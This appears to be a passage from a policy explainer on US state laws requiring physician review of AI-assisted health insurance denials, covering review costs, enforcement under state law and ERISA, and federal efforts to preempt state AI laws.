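Doctors' groups have been among the strongest supporters of human review. In a statement published by the California Senate, Tanya Spirtos, president of the California Medical Association, said that AI "should never replace the expertise and compassion of a trained physician". The association's members also benefit financially when insurers approve more care. An insurer's doctor has usually never met the patient, so the doctor's expertise helps only if she has the relevant facts and the time to read them.

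Accountability is a better argument for human review. A licensed doctor can explain her decision, change her mind during a peer-to-peer call with the patient's surgeon, and lose her license for misconduct. If an insurer could refuse care using software alone, the surgeon would have no reviewer to persuade.

The insurers' trade group in Maryland supported that state's bill, but testified that no insurer ever makes an adverse decision with AI. If that is true, the law should cost insurers little and change few decisions. In *New Maryland Law Regulates Use of AI in Health Care Utilization Management* (2025), Alston & Bird, a law firm that publishes advice for health plans, doubts that more regulation will protect patients in an already burdened system. The firm reports that hospitals spent $25.7 billion contesting denied claims in 2023, 23% more than a year earlier, and that insurers eventually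 paid 69% of those claims. If people made all those denials, as the Maryland insurers say of their own, then human review doesn't prevent expensive disputes. The 69% isn't a rate of medical mistakes, though, because many of the claims may have lacked only a document.

The value of a review depends heavily on how thorough it is. Suppose software recommends 100 refusals, of which 10 are wrong, and a reviewing doctor costs the insurer $150 an hour:

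| Review | Cost for 100 files | Mistakes corrected | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the summary, 4 minutes | $1,000 | 1 | $1,000 |
| Reads the record, 14 minutes | $3,500 | 7 | $500 |

These figures are invented, but they show how a law that requires only a signature, not a proper reading, could lead to the less efficient kind of review. An insurer that wants to comply at the lowest total cost would still choose the four-minute review.

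A proper review also makes small refusals unprofitable. At $150 an hour, 14 minutes of a doctor's time costs $35, so an insurer would lose money by refusing a $20 blood test. If the doctor could sign refusals in batches at 1.2 seconds each, that time would cost 5 cents. Requiring individual review would therefore lead insurers to pay many small claims without contesting them. Patients would avoid some unfair bills, but everyone who pays premiums would cover some unnecessary tests.

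Human review can delay treatment, but the usual law doesn't slow down requests that software can approve. Patients wait when their requests need a closer look, and a slow refusal also delays their appeals. California gives insurers up to five business days to decide a standard request once they have the necessary information, and 72 hours for an urgent one. Nebraska allows seven days for standard requests, but a request counts as approved if the insurer misses the deadline. An insurer there can't save money by hiring too few doctors and letting requests pile up, though it might try to pause the deadline by asking for more information.

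### Enforcement so far

It is unclear whether any state has penalized an insurer under these AI provisions. Two of the laws took effect only in the second half of 2026. Regulators can audit an insurer without publishing the result, so a lack of public cases wouldn't prove that insurers are complying or that regulators are doing nothing.

Alabama would be slow to penalize an insurer. The state must first notify the insurer and give it 30 days to respond. If the response is unsatisfactory, the state may hold a hearing and order the insurer to correct its procedures. It can impose a fine only for repeated violations that amount to a general business practice, and the maximum is $5,000. In the invented example, the insurer would save at least $13,600 by refusing a single colon operation. Suspending the insurer's license is a more serious threat, but regulators may hesitate to do it because members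 need their coverage.

The Labor Department has used an older law, ERISA, to challenge automated denials. KFF describes a case in which the department accused a large claims administrator of denying claims automatically and in bulk, without checking medical necessity for each patient. The settlement set up a fund to compensate members. The case may not have involved AI, but ERISA applied regardless of how simple the program was. ERISA therefore gives members of self-funded plans some protection that the state laws can't.

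Members have found it harder to enforce ERISA themselves. According to KFF, they have not yet succeeded in suits accusing employers of breaching their duties in running health plans. The patients suing Cigna, an insurer rather than an employer, have got further in court but have not proved their claim that it breached its fiduciary duty.

KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) asks who reviews AI's work and how they can override it. State auditors could start to answer these questions by checking a random sample of refusals against the insurer's logs. California, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas already give regulators power to inspect or audit these systems, but it is unclear whether the regulators employ enough people with the right skills to do it.

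### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump wants a national standard to replace many state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds. But an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Congress has so far declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

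In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". KFF notes that the proposal would let states keep enforcing general anti-fraud and consumer protection laws. The proposal has no specific recommendation on insurance claims, so it doesn't settle whether a law such as California's would survive. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 gives state laws that regulate the insurance business some extra protection, because a general federal law usually doesn't override them unless Congress says so.

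The Federal Trade Commission voted in July to seek comments on another approach, a proposed policy statement arguing that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws in some cases. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power. The commission used Colorado's broad AI law as an example, but the state had already replaced that law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the original. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these efforts and notes that none has produced a statute.

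The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would probably not affect the six insurance laws. It covers only developers that train the largest AI models, and it would stop states from adding certain duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It preserves state rules for companies that use AI, which include insurers that review claims with a model bought from another company. In November one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed preserving stronger state rules for developers too.

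Technology companies want one set of rules because complying with many can be expensive. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned that different state definitions of AI products create uncertainty, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Insurers already face this problem. Using software's recommendation to refuse an operation is lawful in Nebraska if it isn't the sole basis for the refusal, but possibly unlawful in Texas if it contributes at all. A national insurer could apply the strictest rule everywhere, but it would then use less software than most states allow.

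The National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress in November to leave states free to regulate how companies use AI in fields the states already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that states may act faster than the new Democratic majorities in Congress.

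States can't give most workers in self-funded plans the protections that other patients have. Congress could, and Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a framework under which people could challenge an important decision made with AI and get a timely review by a qualified person. Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that she names AI-assisted prior authorization as needing human oversight. The Labor Department could act sooner by explaining what a "full and fair" review requires when software recommends denying a claim.
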